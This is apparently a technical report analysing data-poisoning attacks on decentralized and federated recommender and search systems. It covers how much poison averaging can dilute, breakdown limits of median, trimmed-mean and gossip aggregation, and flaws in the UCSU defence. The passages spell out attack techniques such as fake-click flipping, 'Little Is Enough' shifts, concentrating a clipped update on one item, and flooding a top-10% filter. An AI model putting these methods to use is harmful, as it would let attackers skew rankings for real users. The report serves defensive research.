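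The server's redistribution doesn't carry over to a decentralized system. A federated server sends everyone the same item table, so six accounts can affect 6,040 people without contacting them. In decentralized training, if neighbours are matched only once and everyone has 50, six accounts would reach at most 300 people directly, or 5% of the network.

Yan, Hao and colleagues tested PipAttack on a system with a server. The attack used six accounts to put its target item in the top five recommendations of every user on MovieLens-1M. Zheng and colleagues point out that poisoning a decentralized recommender poses different challenges from poisoning a federated one, so a 0.1% share of attackers that is enough with a server may not be enough between peers.

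The single-account sabotage also depends on a central view. To cancel the honest updates on Ana's device exactly, a malicious peer would have to know what all her other peers were about to send, but it receives only the gradients its own neighbours send it. The random-noise attack doesn't need this information and should transfer more easily, although each account could still damage only the users it reaches.

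## How averaging dilutes a few poisoned updates and yields to many

If one of Ana's 50 peers is malicious and her device averages all 50 models, the poisoned model gets 2% of the weight. One such average would hardly change her recommendations. But her device averages again each round, and the malicious peer can push in the same direction every time. How much these pushes accumulate depends on how much of each one the training on her device undoes before the next.

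### A model of dilution and repair

The following example is original to this report. Suppose that without an attack, every honest user would end up with the same model, *h*. Malicious users always send the same poisoned model, *a*. In each round, every honest device averages the models in circulation, a share β of which are poisoned. It then trains on its owner's data, which moves the average a fraction *g* of the way back towards *h*.

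Let *x* be the position of the honest models on the line between the two, with 0 at *h* and 1 at *a*. Averaging moves them from *x* to (1 − β)*x* + β, and training then removes a fraction *g* of that distance:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-g)\left[(1-\beta)x_t+\beta\right]$$

With β at 1% and *g* at 5%, honest models that start at *h* are 0.95% of the way to *a* after one round and 1.84% after two. As the displacement grows, local training removes more of it each round, until the two effects balance. Setting $x_{t+1}=x_t$ gives the steady displacement:

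$$x=\frac{(1-g)\beta}{g+\beta-g\beta}$$

In this example it is 16%, or sixteen times the poison's share of any single average. The honest models cover half that distance in about 11 rounds. If the attackers then left, local training would halve the damage roughly every 14 rounds.

| Poisoned share of each average | *g* = 1% | *g* = 5% | *g* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 4% |
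| 5% | 83% | 49% | 17% |
| 20% | 95% | 79% | 44% |

Averaging dilutes the poison well when the poisoned share is much smaller than *g*. Once the share is much larger than *g*, honest training is too weak to offset it. The honest models sit halfway to the poisoned one when β = *g*/(1 − *g*), which is 1.0% for the first column, 5.3% for the second and 25% for the third. This turning point depends on how strongly users learn from their own data between exchanges, which in turn depends on the learning rate, the amount of new data and how consistent that data is.

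In the MovieLens experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that quality held at a 1% malicious share and dropped notably at 5%. The middle column fits these two observations, but many other combinations of *g* and *a* would fit them equally well, and nobody has measured *g* for that system.

### What the attackers send

The displacement is a fraction of the distance from *h* to *a*, and the attackers choose *a*. Suppose recommendations go wrong once honest models have moved one unit from *h*. With *g* at 5%, attackers who send a model two units away need a share of 5.3%. They need 0.6% if their model is ten units away and 0.05% if it is a hundred units away. In general, moving honest models a fraction *d* of the way to *a* takes a share of

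$$\beta=\frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\frac{d}{1-d}$$

An attacker can also avoid sending models that look extreme. Suppose each poisoned model sits a small fixed distance *s* beyond the honest models' current position. Averaging then moves the honest models by β*s* in every round, however far they have already gone, and the steady displacement becomes (1 − *g*)β*s*/*g*. With β at 20% and *g* at 5%, the honest models end up 3.8*s* from *h*, even though no poisoned model was ever more than *s* from them. With *g* at 1%, they end up about 20*s* from *h*.

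The calculation changes again when devices exchange gradients, as in the MovieLens experiment. Suppose the honest gradient grows in proportion to the displacement, with strength *c*, and each poisoned gradient has a fixed size *p*. The two balance when (1 − β)*cx* = β*p*, so

$$x=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{c}$$

For an unpopular film, the item share replaces β. In the earlier example, the 10 poisoned updates were averaged with about 20 honest ones, so they would displace the film about 50 times as far as if all 990 honest participants had sent updates for it.

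### Why a list can hold and then change

Displacement grows smoothly with the malicious share, but a recommendation list changes only when one item's score passes another's. In the example with four films, honest training leaves film D at (0.1, 0.1). Suppose the attackers send a copy of the item table with only film D changed, to (0.7, 0.7). As the honest tables move towards the attackers' table, Ana's score for D rises from 0.12 towards 0.84. Film D replaces film C on her list of two when its score passes 0.38, and takes first place from film B when it passes 0.70.

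With *g* at 5%, the formula above gives the malicious share at which each change happens:

| Person | Film D enters the list of two | Film D takes first place |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1.5% | 12% |
| Ana | 3.0% | 22% |
| Chloe | 7.0% | 26% |

At a 1% share, D's score has already risen for everyone, but no list has changed. The exposure ratio ER@2 then climbs from 0 to 1 between 1.5% and 7%. Each person's favourite stays in first place until at least 12%, so nDCG doesn't fall before then. As on MovieLens, promotion comes before the loss of quality, because D only has to beat the weakest film on a list to get in.

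The gap between the two effects also depends on how hard the attackers push the film. If they send film D at (7, 7) instead, D is on every list by the time they make up 0.28% of participants, and it first tops a list at 0.34%. A larger push needs fewer accounts but makes it harder to promote the film without also damaging the rankings.

A model that ranks by multiplying and adding can change even more abruptly. Suppose every number in the poisoned model is the negative of the honest one. The mixture is then (1 − 2*x*)*h*. When *x* is below one half, every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same, but above one half the order reverses. With *g* at 5%, users would see the honest model's ranking at a 5% malicious share and the reverse of it at 6%.

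Real systems should change more gradually than this. Poisoned updates are rarely an exact mirror image of honest ones, and the margins between items on users' lists vary across thousands of users. Exposure will rise steeply only where many users' margins are similar.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a fixed *a*, but attackers can change what they send from round to round. Pushes in random directions would partly cancel out, while an attack that adapts to the honest models could do more harm than a fixed one. If nothing limits the size of an update, attackers can also make *a* as distant as they like, as in the single-account sabotage.

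It also gives every honest user the same *h*. If tastes differ, averaging pulls each user's model away from that user's ideal even without an attack. With *g* at 5%, each model would settle 95% of the way from its user's ideal to the average of everyone's ideals, though private user embeddings reduce this shift. Someone with unusual tastes gains less from the exchange, so it takes less poison to outweigh that gain.

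One remedy is to collaborate less. If a device gives half the weight to the incoming average and half to its own model, a 20% malicious share acts like 10%, and the displacement falls from 79% to 66%. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini et al., 2024) analyses this trade-off for systems with a server and derives conditions under which full collaboration does strictly worse than a partly personal model. The right amount of collaboration depends on how much users' data differ and on the fraction of adversaries the system must tolerate. The paper's experiments cover estimating averages and sorting data into two classes, so they support the principle but don't provide a figure for recommenders.

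The model also can't show the point at which users would do better alone, because it assumes that a user who trained alone would reach *h*. Real users exchange updates because their own data isn't enough to get there.

### Twenty malicious nodes in a search network

Gregoriadis and colleagues measured what plain averaging does when a high share of nodes is malicious, although they studied search rather than recommendation. In these tests, 20 of the 100 nodes are malicious. The nodes take turns searching. After each search, a node trains its ranking model to put the documents its simulated user clicked above those the user saw but skipped, then sends the model to 7 random peers. After 30,000 searches in total, each node has run 300 searches and received about 2,100 models. For an honest node, about 420 of those models are poisoned.

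They tested three attacks on undefended nodes, which average in every model they receive:

- FLIP uses fake clicks. Malicious users click irrelevant documents and avoid relevant ones, then send the model they have trained on those clicks. They need to know nothing about anyone else.
- LIE, short for "Little Is Enough", takes the average of the honest models and shifts every weight by a multiple of its standard deviation. The attacker sees all the honest models.
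- IPM, or inner product manipulation, starts from the victim's own model, works out the training step that one search would produce, and moves ten times as far in the opposite direction.

There are three kinds of simulated users. A "perfect" user examines every result, always clicks the most relevant ones and never clicks an irrelevant one. A "navigational" user looks for one good result and tends to stop after finding it. An "informational" user clicks many results, including many irrelevant ones. These are the average nDCG@10 scores of honest nodes on WEB30K, one of four web-search datasets. The oracle is the reference system whose nodes ignore malicious peers.

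| System | Perfect clicks | Navigational clicks | Informational clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.415 | 0.375 | 0.335 |
| Local only | 0.326 | 0.305 | 0.278 |
| No defence, FLIP | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| No defence, LIE | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.123 |
| No defence, IPM | 0.219 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

When 20% of participants were malicious, honest nodes with no defence did worse than nodes training alone. This held on all four datasets, in all 36 combinations of dataset, click type and attack. The gap was smallest under the LIE attack on Istella with perfect clicks, where undefended nodes scored 0.483 and nodes training alone scored 0.500.

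FLIP did the most damage even though it needs the least information. On Istella with perfect clicks, it lowered the score from 0.565 for the oracle to 0.004. The ranking looks reversed rather than merely poor, which fits the reversal described above, since malicious users' click probabilities nearly mirror those of perfect users.

LIE is more puzzling. Gregoriadis and colleagues explain that their honest nodes take turns and so have very similar models, which reduces the attack to a nearly honest model with a little noise. Yet on WEB30K, undefended nodes lost between 41% and 63% of the oracle's score under this attack. The damage probably accumulates because the shift LIE adds, unlike noise, always has the same sign. It follows the honest models and pushes them a little further each round, as in the moving version of the model. If accumulation is the cause, reversing the sign at random every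 round should remove most of the damage.

IPM allows a rough estimate of how update size trades off against the malicious share. Suppose undefended nodes give each arriving model a weight of one half, as the oracle does with honest ones. Each poisoned model then takes its victim five steps back. At a 20% malicious share, about 1.4 poisoned models arrive per round, so the average honest node moves about seven steps back for every step forward. The backward steps would outweigh the forward ones at any share above about 3%. If the poisoned steps were no longer than the honest ones, a 20% share would undo only 0.7 of each step forward. This agrees with the researchers' observation that smaller reversed steps did only marginal harm.

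Under IPM on MQ2007, the smallest dataset, undefended nodes score 0.259 with all three kinds of clicks, and the reported variation between nodes is zero. This is odd because different click data should not produce identical rankers. Perhaps the weights grew so large that the models stopped working. If so, these scores show that the attack destroyed the models, but they can't be used to compare how much damage it did with each kind of click.

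Merging models one at a time also dilutes poison less evenly than averaging a batch. A node that averages its own model equally with seven others gives a single poisoned model an eighth of the weight. If it instead merges each model as it arrives, giving it half the weight, the latest arrival makes up half of the node's model, and about one time in five that arrival is malicious. Poison still gets about 20% of the weight on average, but some users have mostly poisoned models while others have nearly clean ones.

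These tests of undefended nodes use only one malicious share, 20%. The share at which these attacks make collaborative training worse than training alone is therefore below 20%, but the results don't show how far below. The researchers tested shares from 0% to 50% only on nodes using their own defence, which checks each model against the user's past clicks.

### From 10% to 40% with a server

Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, varied the malicious share under plain averaging. Their search system has a server and 10 participants, of whom 1, 2, 3 or 4 are malicious. The participants might be hospitals that want to search patient records together without sharing them. In each of 10,000 rounds, every participant runs five searches, and the server averages all 10 models and sends the result back. Wang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Effective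 and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, includes the same experiments as a chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

This is a clean test of averaging because chance plays no part in who receives poisoned models. With two malicious participants, exactly 20% of the models in every average are poisoned. Gregoriadis and colleagues later borrowed this attack under the name FLIP.

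Ranking quality fell as the number of attackers rose. With navigational or informational clicks, a 20% malicious share was enough to cause significant harm. With perfect clicks, losses were considerable only when many more participants were malicious. A single attacker out of 10 had relatively little effect. Informational clicks were the most vulnerable on all four datasets, and a small neural network showed the same pattern as the simpler ranker. Wang and Zuccon present these results as curves rather than exact scores. Because they varied the malicious share in steps of ten percentage points, readers can only roughly estimate the share at which quality starts to degrade.

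LIE was generally weaker than fake clicks in this experiment. The attackers in this version see only their own models, so a lone attacker at a 10% share would measure a standard deviation of zero and send an honest update. These weak results therefore don't contradict LIE's strong results in the search network, where attackers saw every honest model.

The results for fake clicks are harder to reconcile. With perfect clicks and a 20% malicious share, the federated system lost little, while the gossip network, which has no server, fell from 0.415 to 0.089. This may be because every participant in the federated system replaces its model with the server's average each round, so a malicious model is never more than five searches away from the honest ones. Eight participants push forwards and two push back, so the average still moves forwards. A malicious node in a gossip network could instead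 ignore the models it receives and keep training its own on fake clicks, moving it further and further from the honest ones. In the averaging model, the gossip attackers would then send a distant *a*, while the federated attackers would send only a small push that follows the honest models.

Other differences could contribute. Federated participants run 50,000 searches each rather than 300, and gossip nodes may give too much weight to the latest model they receive. Running the gossip experiment with malicious nodes that reset to an honest model before each search would show how much the starting point matters.

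### Why noisy clicks help the attacker

An informational user clicks an irrelevant document 40% of the time and a highly relevant one 90% of the time. Suppose a page shows one highly relevant document and nine irrelevant ones, and no user stops early. The informational user would make 4.5 clicks on average, including 3.6 misleading clicks on irrelevant documents. A perfect user would always click only the relevant document, and a malicious user would always click only the nine irrelevant ones.

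Navigational users make fewer mistakes, with a 5% chance of clicking an irrelevant document. But unlike malicious users, who never stop early, they stop 90% of the time after clicking a highly relevant document, so they examine fewer results and give their device fewer comparisons to learn from.

Both kinds of behaviour weaken the honest push. If noise halved it, the six honest participants in a group of 10 would contribute only as much as three, and the four attackers would outweigh them. With perfect clicks, the six would outweigh the attackers. Halving the honest push lowers the break-even share of attackers in this simple count from 50% to 33%.

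Wang offers some support for treating noise as weaker learning. In an experiment without attackers, results did not differ significantly between giving each participant a different kind of click and giving everyone a mix. Wang suggests that noise affects how fast a ranker converges but not where it ends up. In the averaging model, slower learning means a smaller *g*. Halving *g* from 5% to 2.5% roughly halves the malicious share needed to reach the halfway point, from 5.3% to 2.6%.

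Wang and Zuccon give a somewhat different explanation. They argue that perfect clicks make honest updates very similar, so attackers need more accounts to inject enough noise without robust aggregation detecting them. This may be true of defended systems, but the difference between click types also appeared under plain averaging, which doesn't detect anything.

Click noise helps some attacks more than others. In the search network, undefended nodes under LIE kept 59% of the oracle's score with perfect clicks, 47% with navigational clicks and 37% with informational ones. Noise probably helps LIE both by weakening honest learning and by widening the spread between honest models, which determines the size of the attacker's shift. Under IPM, the proportion hardly changed (53%, 57% and 58%), perhaps because the attacker reverses a step computed from the same noisy clicks. FLIP ruined the rankings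 even with perfect clicks, so noise could do little further damage.

Recommenders often learn from evidence no clearer than a click. In the MovieLens experiment, even one-star ratings counted as interest, so some of the honest training data was misleading. A system trained only on high ratings might tolerate a larger malicious share, but it would also have less data, which could weaken honest training again.

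## The largest malicious share that robust aggregation can tolerate

As the single-account sabotage showed, one participant can move a plain average as far as they like if updates can be any size. A plain average therefore cannot tolerate any malicious share.

A median or a trimmed mean removes this power as long as the malicious share is small enough. Suppose seven honest peers would send 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 for one number in film D's embedding. The attacker takes over these peers one at a time, in that order, and has each send 100. The trimmed mean here drops the two highest and two lowest updates and averages the remaining three.

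| Malicious peers out of 7 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 (14%) | 14.4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 (29%) | 28.7 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 (43%) | 42.9 | 33.4 | 0.13 |
| 4 (57%) | 57.2 | 66.7 | 100 |

The breakdown point is the malicious share beyond which a method can no longer guarantee a bounded error. It is zero for the mean, two in seven for this trimmed mean and just under one half for the median. Attackers still have some influence below the breakdown point. With three malicious peers, the median has moved from the middle of the original honest values to the highest of them.

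A cleverer rule can't get past one half. Suppose three peers send 0 and three send 1, and either group could be the malicious one. The device receives the same six numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. The attacker can make the error as large as they like by moving the groups further apart. (A device that also tests updates on its owner's data has extra information, so the argument doesn't limit it in the same way.)

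### Why differing data lowers the ceiling

Honest peers rarely agree as neatly as in these examples. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much their disagreement costs. In their setting, a server combines gradients from *n* participants, *f* of them malicious, and tries to minimize the average prediction error of the honest ones. They assume that honest gradients satisfy

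$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i-\nabla L_H\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2$$

for every possible model. Here *H* is the set of honest participants, $\nabla L_i$ is participant *i*'s gradient and $\nabla L_H$ is the honest average. The left side measures how widely honest gradients spread around that average. *G* covers the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. *B* covers the extra disagreement that appears as the model moves away from it. Under this condition, a method can guarantee a bounded error only if

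$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The ceiling is one half when *B* is zero, a quarter when *B*² is 2, and 10% when *B*² is 8.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the formula comes from. Ten users train the embedding of an arthouse film. Three want to move it to one position, three want to move it to another, and four have no data on the film and send zeros. Either group of three could be malicious. The embedding doesn't affect the four users with no data, so the best position for the honest users is the one that the honest group of three wants. The server can't tell which group that is, so 30% malicious is already too many. The formula gives the same limit, since three equal gradients and four zeros give a *B*² of 4/3, and 1/(2 + 4/3) is 30%.

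The same calculation works for any item. If a fraction *r* of honest users update it, all with the same gradient, then *B*² = (1 − *r*)/*r* and the ceiling becomes *r*/(1 + *r*). The earlier count of updates gives the same limit, because half of the item's non-zero updates are poisoned when malicious users make up this share of the population. The table applies this formula to an item that no honest user has chosen, with four contrast samples per choice.

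| Dataset | Honest users who update the item | *B*² | Ceiling on the population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 19% | 4.3 | 16% |
| Steam | 2.4% | 41 | 2.3% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.35% | 285 | 0.35% |

The condition must hold for every model, including one in which only this item's embedding is wrong. So if gradients keep growing with the error, as they do for squared error, the least updated item determines the largest malicious share that the whole item table can tolerate. Above that share, a rule can still protect such an item by ignoring all updates to it, but then the model never learns the item's correct embedding.

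Staying below the ceiling doesn't bring the error down to zero either. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for some data satisfying their condition, every method must leave an error of at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

where μ describes how sharply the honest prediction error rises around its minimum. With 100 participants and a *B*² of 2, the middle fraction is 0.01 for one malicious participant, 0.17 for 10, 1 for 20 and 6 for 24. At 25 the denominator reaches zero and the guarantee disappears. Most of the increase comes just before the ceiling, so a system designed to run close to it could be in trouble long before it formally breaks.

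### Ten honest participants with one digit each

Allouah and colleagues also tested how few malicious participants can make robust aggregation fail when honest data differ as much as possible. Ten honest participants, each with images of only one digit, trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Between one and nine malicious participants joined them and sent gradients with the sign reversed.

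The server used one of four rules: the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median or Krum. The first two work on each number in the updates separately. The geometric median picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and Krum keeps a single update that lies close to many others. Before applying the rule, the server replaced each update with an average of the updates nearest to it, which usually makes these rules more robust.

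All four rules failed when around a quarter of participants were malicious, far short of one half. The failure point is above a quarter in the paper's main text but below a quarter in its appendix. With ten honest participants, three malicious ones make up 23% of the total and four make up 29%, so the experiment could not have tested exactly a quarter. A *B*² of 2 would explain a ceiling of a quarter, although the failure of four rules doesn't prove that every rule would fail.

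A participant whose training data contains only threes sends gradients that differ sharply from everyone else's. An aggregation rule that penalizes unusual updates will tend to discard that participant's contribution along with the attacker's, and nobody else can replace it.

Recommendation data have much the same problem. Someone who watches only horror films sends updates for films that most other people never watch, and people who have watched the same film may disagree about it. The digit experiment is an extreme case, though, because most people watch more than one genre, and each device can store part of its owner's taste in the private user embedding rather than in the shared item table. Matching people by taste should also make their neighbours' updates more alike.

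Training can sometimes tolerate more than a quarter of participants being malicious, even when honest participants hold different data. In another experiment by Allouah and colleagues, seven honest participants each held a single data point for a linear regression, and three malicious participants tried four different attacks. Training with a trimmed mean converged with 30% of participants malicious. The tolerable share evidently depends on the task and on how unevenly the data are spread.

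### What a sparse network can tolerate

Without a server, attackers gain another advantage because they can send different models to different neighbours. Suppose the participants form three equally large groups, and everyone exchanges models with everyone else, including those in other groups. The first two groups are honest, with everyone in the first holding model *x* and everyone in the second holding model *y*. The third group is malicious and sends *x* to the first group and *y* to the second.

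A device in the first group receives *x* from two groups and *y* from the other. It would receive the same values if the third group were honest and the second malicious. In that case all the honest devices would already agree on *x*, so the device should keep *x*. The second group should keep *y* for the same reason. The two honest groups therefore never move closer together, even though only a third of the participants are malicious.

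*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) extends this argument to networks where each participant is linked to only some of the others. Its limit depends on the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, a measure of how well connected that part is. This connectivity is low when only a few links join two large groups, even if participants have many links within their own group.

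Algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two nodes share a link. Suppose 26 honest users form two groups of 13, and each user has links to everyone in their own group and to 8 people in the other. If one group's models have the value +1 and the other's have −1, each of a user's 8 outside links contributes a difference of 2. The total pull on each user is therefore 16, which is the network's algebraic connectivity.

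Let *b* be the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest user has. (Gaucher and colleagues use total weights, which are the same thing when all links count equally.) If μ₂ is the algebraic connectivity, their upper bound is

$$b<\frac{\mu_2}{2}$$

Once *b* reaches half of μ₂, no method can guarantee from these two numbers alone that honest models will get closer to their original average. In the network of 26 users, this happens at 8 malicious neighbours, which equals the number of honest links to the other group, so a user can no longer tell real disagreement from fake.

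Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical rule that comes within a factor of two of this limit. Each device calculates the difference between each neighbour's model and its own, shortens any difference longer than the 2*b*-th longest to that length, and adds up all the differences to get its next step. If the distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 50 and the designer allows for one malicious neighbour (*b* = 1), the cut-off is 3, so the difference of 50 shrinks to 3. The rule's guarantee holds when *b* is below μ₂/4.

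The table applies both limits to two groups of 13 honest users, with a different number of links between the groups in each row. The row with 8 links describes a network that Gaucher and colleagues used in their tests.

| Links from each user to the other group | Algebraic connectivity | Malicious neighbours that rule out a guarantee | Most that the practical rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (everyone) | 26 | 13 of 38 | 6 of 31 |
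| 8 | 16 | 8 of 28 | 3 of 23 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 of 16 | 0 |

On a fully connected network, the upper bound is one third of all participants, and the practical rule guarantees robustness up to one fifth if everyone's model arrives on time. If devices stop waiting for late neighbours, attackers can exploit the missing honest models, and the basic guarantee falls to one ninth. A sharper calculation in the same paper raises it to about 13%.

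Sparse networks can have much lower limits. A recommender that matches people by taste may create a network with many links inside each group and few between groups, which is the kind that does badly. But the theorem is about bringing everyone closer to one common average, which horror fans and romance fans may not need. Losing this guarantee could therefore matter less for their recommendations than for a shared image classifier.

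The number *b* also describes the honest user with the most malicious peers, not the average honest user. When peers change every round, the corresponding quantity is the effective adversarial fraction, which reflects the worst draw of peers that any honest user gets during training. In a system with 10% malicious users, the malicious share among some honest user's peers can therefore exceed a 20% limit.

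### A breakdown point for rankings

A plain average can tolerate some malicious participants if nobody can send an extreme value. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) studies such a system. Each user holds a ranking of the same items, pairs of linked users repeatedly average what they hold, and everyone ends up with an estimate of the group's ranking. The method combines votes and doesn't train a recommender, but it shows how a rising malicious share affects an ordered list.

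Its simplest voting rule, Borda, orders items by their average rank. Suppose 60 of 100 users rank three films A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, A, C. Film A's average rank is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Film B's is 1.6 and film C's is 3, so the group's ranking is A, B, C.

Le Caillec and colleagues define a breakdown function that gives the smallest fraction of votes an attacker must change to reverse at least δ pairs of items:

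$$\varepsilon^*(\delta)=\min\left\{\frac{b}{N}:\ \text{changing } b \text{ of } N \text{ votes can reverse at least } \delta \text{ pairs}\right\}$$

To reverse the order of A and B with the fewest changed votes, the attacker changes votes from A, B, C to B, C, A. Each changed vote raises A's average rank by 0.02 and lowers B's by 0.01, which shrinks the gap of 0.2 by 0.03. The attacker therefore needs to change at least seven votes. The other values in this example are calculated similarly.

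| Pairs reversed, at least | Votes the attacker must change | Example of the new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | B, A, C |
| 2 | 41% | B, C, A |
| 3 | 51% | C, B, A |

So even this small system has no single breakdown point. An attacker needs 7% of the votes to put film B first and 51% to put film C first. Putting B first is the smallest possible error when measured by the number of reversed pairs, but it fully achieves the goal of an attacker promoting B.

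Computing the exact breakdown function may take far too long for larger problems, so Le Caillec and colleagues derive a lower bound on it. They divide the distance the averages can move before the order changes by twice the length of the longest possible vote. For Borda, that distance is the smallest gap between average ranks divided by √2, or 0.14 here. A vote containing the ranks 1, 2 and 3 has length √14, or 3.74. The lower bound is therefore 0.14/(2 × 3.74), or 1.9%, compared with a true value of 7%.

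A second bound describes how tolerance changes during gossip. It concerns the average state of the honest users after *t* exchanges:

$$\varepsilon_t\ge\left(\frac{\sqrt{\xi_t^2+4q(1+\zeta_t)}-\xi_t}{2(1+\zeta_t)}\right)^2,\qquad q=\frac{\varepsilon^-\delta}{\binom{m}{2}}$$

Here ε⁻ is the floor just calculated and *m* is the number of items. The term ξ falls from 1 towards 0 as honest users' differences even out, which raises the bound. The term ζ rises from 0 towards 1 as false votes spread, which lowers it. In the three-film example with δ = 1, the guaranteed share starts at 0.004% and ends at about 0.3%. (The paper's text gives a limit twice as high, but its formula tends to this lower value.)

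The guarantee therefore improves overall as gossip proceeds, but the tolerance measured in a simulation did not keep improving. The simulation had 3,000 users and seven items. Honest users held noisy versions of one ranking, and corrupted users held its exact reverse. Between 10,000 and 20,000 exchanges, the share of corrupted users needed to disturb the result fell slightly as the false rankings spread.

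Le Caillec and colleagues compared Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes each item wins and loses. Copeland was easier to disturb early on but had smaller errors in the end. Both rules withstood much larger malicious shares than they are guaranteed to tolerate, which for Copeland in this set-up would be about 1.4%.

The attackers in this model cast a false vote and then average honestly, whereas a real attacker could keep sending the original false vote in every exchange, giving it more weight each time. Le Caillec and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such manipulation. They also ran the method on film ratings from 400 MovieLens users, but they included no attackers and checked only that it converged.

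### Guarantees and visible damage

In the three-film example, an attacker with 3% of the votes is above the guaranteed floor but still can't change anything. The same can happen with the other limits. Gaucher and colleagues point out that exceeding their bound doesn't necessarily make a particular method fail on a particular network, because the proof relies on a particularly bad arrangement of attackers. In a regression with 20 honest participants, the error guarantee of Allouah and colleagues became useless when more than a quarter of all participants were malicious, because it allowed a larger error than the model had before training. They attribute this to the proof rather than to the method.

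An observed threshold has the opposite weakness, because it holds only for the attacks that were tried, and a better attack could lower it. Gaucher and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk for rules that trim extreme updates. These rules discard the updates from a clumsy attack, so training proceeds as if nobody had attacked, and the rule looks stronger than it is.

These limits also do not rule out the promotion of a single item. Most of them concern the error of the whole model, and one film is a tiny part of that model. The item table for MovieLens-1M has 3,706 films with 32 numbers each, or about 119,000 numbers. Suppose 99 honest users and one malicious user all exchange such tables, and each number in an honest copy typically differs from the honest average by an amount *s*. The Euclidean distance between two honest tables is then about 490*s*.

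The malicious user can send a table that is no farther than usual from each honest one but put the whole difference into film D. The clipping rule then leaves the table unchanged. Each of film D's 32 numbers in that table is off by about 86*s*, and one round of exchange moves the honest copies by 1/99 of that, or 0.9*s* per number. A malicious share of 1% is therefore enough to move the film by nearly the normal spread between users in one round, and the attacker can push again in the next. Local training would undo some of this, but the robustness guarantee doesn't determine how much.

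Taking the median of each number separately prevents this trick, because a smaller deviation on one film doesn't let the attacker make a larger one on another. But it doesn't reliably stop promotion either. On Steam, the attack by Yan, Hao and colleagues succeeded against it with an estimated item share only half of what the median can theoretically withstand.

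## How measured defences hold up as the share rises

Zheng and colleagues, whose attack put a film in front of 86% of MovieLens users, also propose a defence called User-level Clipping with Sparsified Updating (UCSU). Each user's device can run it without a server and without knowing how many neighbours are malicious. They apply UCSU only to the gradients for the item table, because they expect there to be enough honest users to keep poison out of the network's weights.

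### Clipping each neighbour's update

The first step shortens any gradient longer than a cap μ and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$\nabla V_k \leftarrow \nabla V_k\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\mu}{\lVert\nabla V_k\rVert}\right)$$

With μ at 1, a malicious neighbour gains nothing by sending a gradient of length 100 instead of length 1. But the cap applies to each neighbour separately. If $M_i$ is the set of user *i*'s malicious neighbours, all their poison together can still reach

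$$\Big\lVert\sum_{k\in M_i}\nabla V_k\Big\rVert\le\mu\,|M_i|$$

One malicious neighbour out of 50 can therefore move the average by up to 0.02, and ten can move it by up to 0.2. Under random matching, raising the malicious share from 1% to 20% increases the total that gets past the cap twentyfold on average. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still succeed by adding malicious neighbours.

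As with Gaucher and colleagues' clipping rule, a malicious user can put the whole permitted length of a gradient into one film. An average MovieLens-1M user trains on about 133 films and four contrast samples for each, so an honest gradient of length 1 spread evenly over all of them would have about 0.04 for each film.

### Applying only the largest updates

UCSU therefore adds a second step. The device stores the gradients it receives in a memory bank, applies only the largest 10% and deletes the rest. It also sets the cap at the gradients' average length instead of a fixed number. Zheng and colleagues argue that poisoned gradients start out small because attackers are outnumbered, so they rarely reach the top 10%. The poison would have to build up first, and honest gradients would dilute it in the meantime.

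If the device deletes whatever it doesn't use, it seems nothing could build up in the bank. A bigger problem is that attackers choose the size of their own gradients. Suppose the device ranks whole gradients by size and most honest ones are smaller than the cap. Five malicious neighbours out of 50 who always send gradients at the cap would take all five places in the top 10%, and no honest update would get through. Under plain clipping, the same five neighbours would supply only a tenth of the updates.

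The moving cap could also backfire. If 49 neighbours send gradients of length 1 and one sends a gradient of length 1,000, the average length is about 21, so the malicious gradient is still 21 times as long as an honest one after capping. The pseudocode avoids this by applying the fixed cap first, but the text describes the average as a replacement for the fixed cap. The median length would be safer in either case.

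PAMN exploits none of these weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues report that, on MovieLens with 1% of accounts malicious, UCSU countered the promotion effectively with a negligible loss of recommendation quality. Clipping alone also had little effect on quality but stopped only part of the promotion.

The median and Krum did reduce promotion, but quality fell so far that Zheng and colleagues call the loss unacceptable. Sparse updates probably explain this, because they pull the median to zero. The version of Krum in these tests keeps, for each item, the one gradient closest to the average, which will usually be a zero as well. (The paper describes its median as outputting the mean of the values, presumably by mistake.)

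Removing only the selection of large gradients from UCSU raised the target's exposure, and removing only clipping stopped the defence from working.

These tests all use a 1% share, since the sweep from 0.2% to 5% had no defence. A 1% share is easy for UCSU because, under random matching, only about one user in 7,000 would have five or more malicious neighbours. At a 10% share, 57% of users would have that many. Nobody has measured at what share between 1% and 10%, if any, UCSU stops working.

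### Checking a model against one's own clicks

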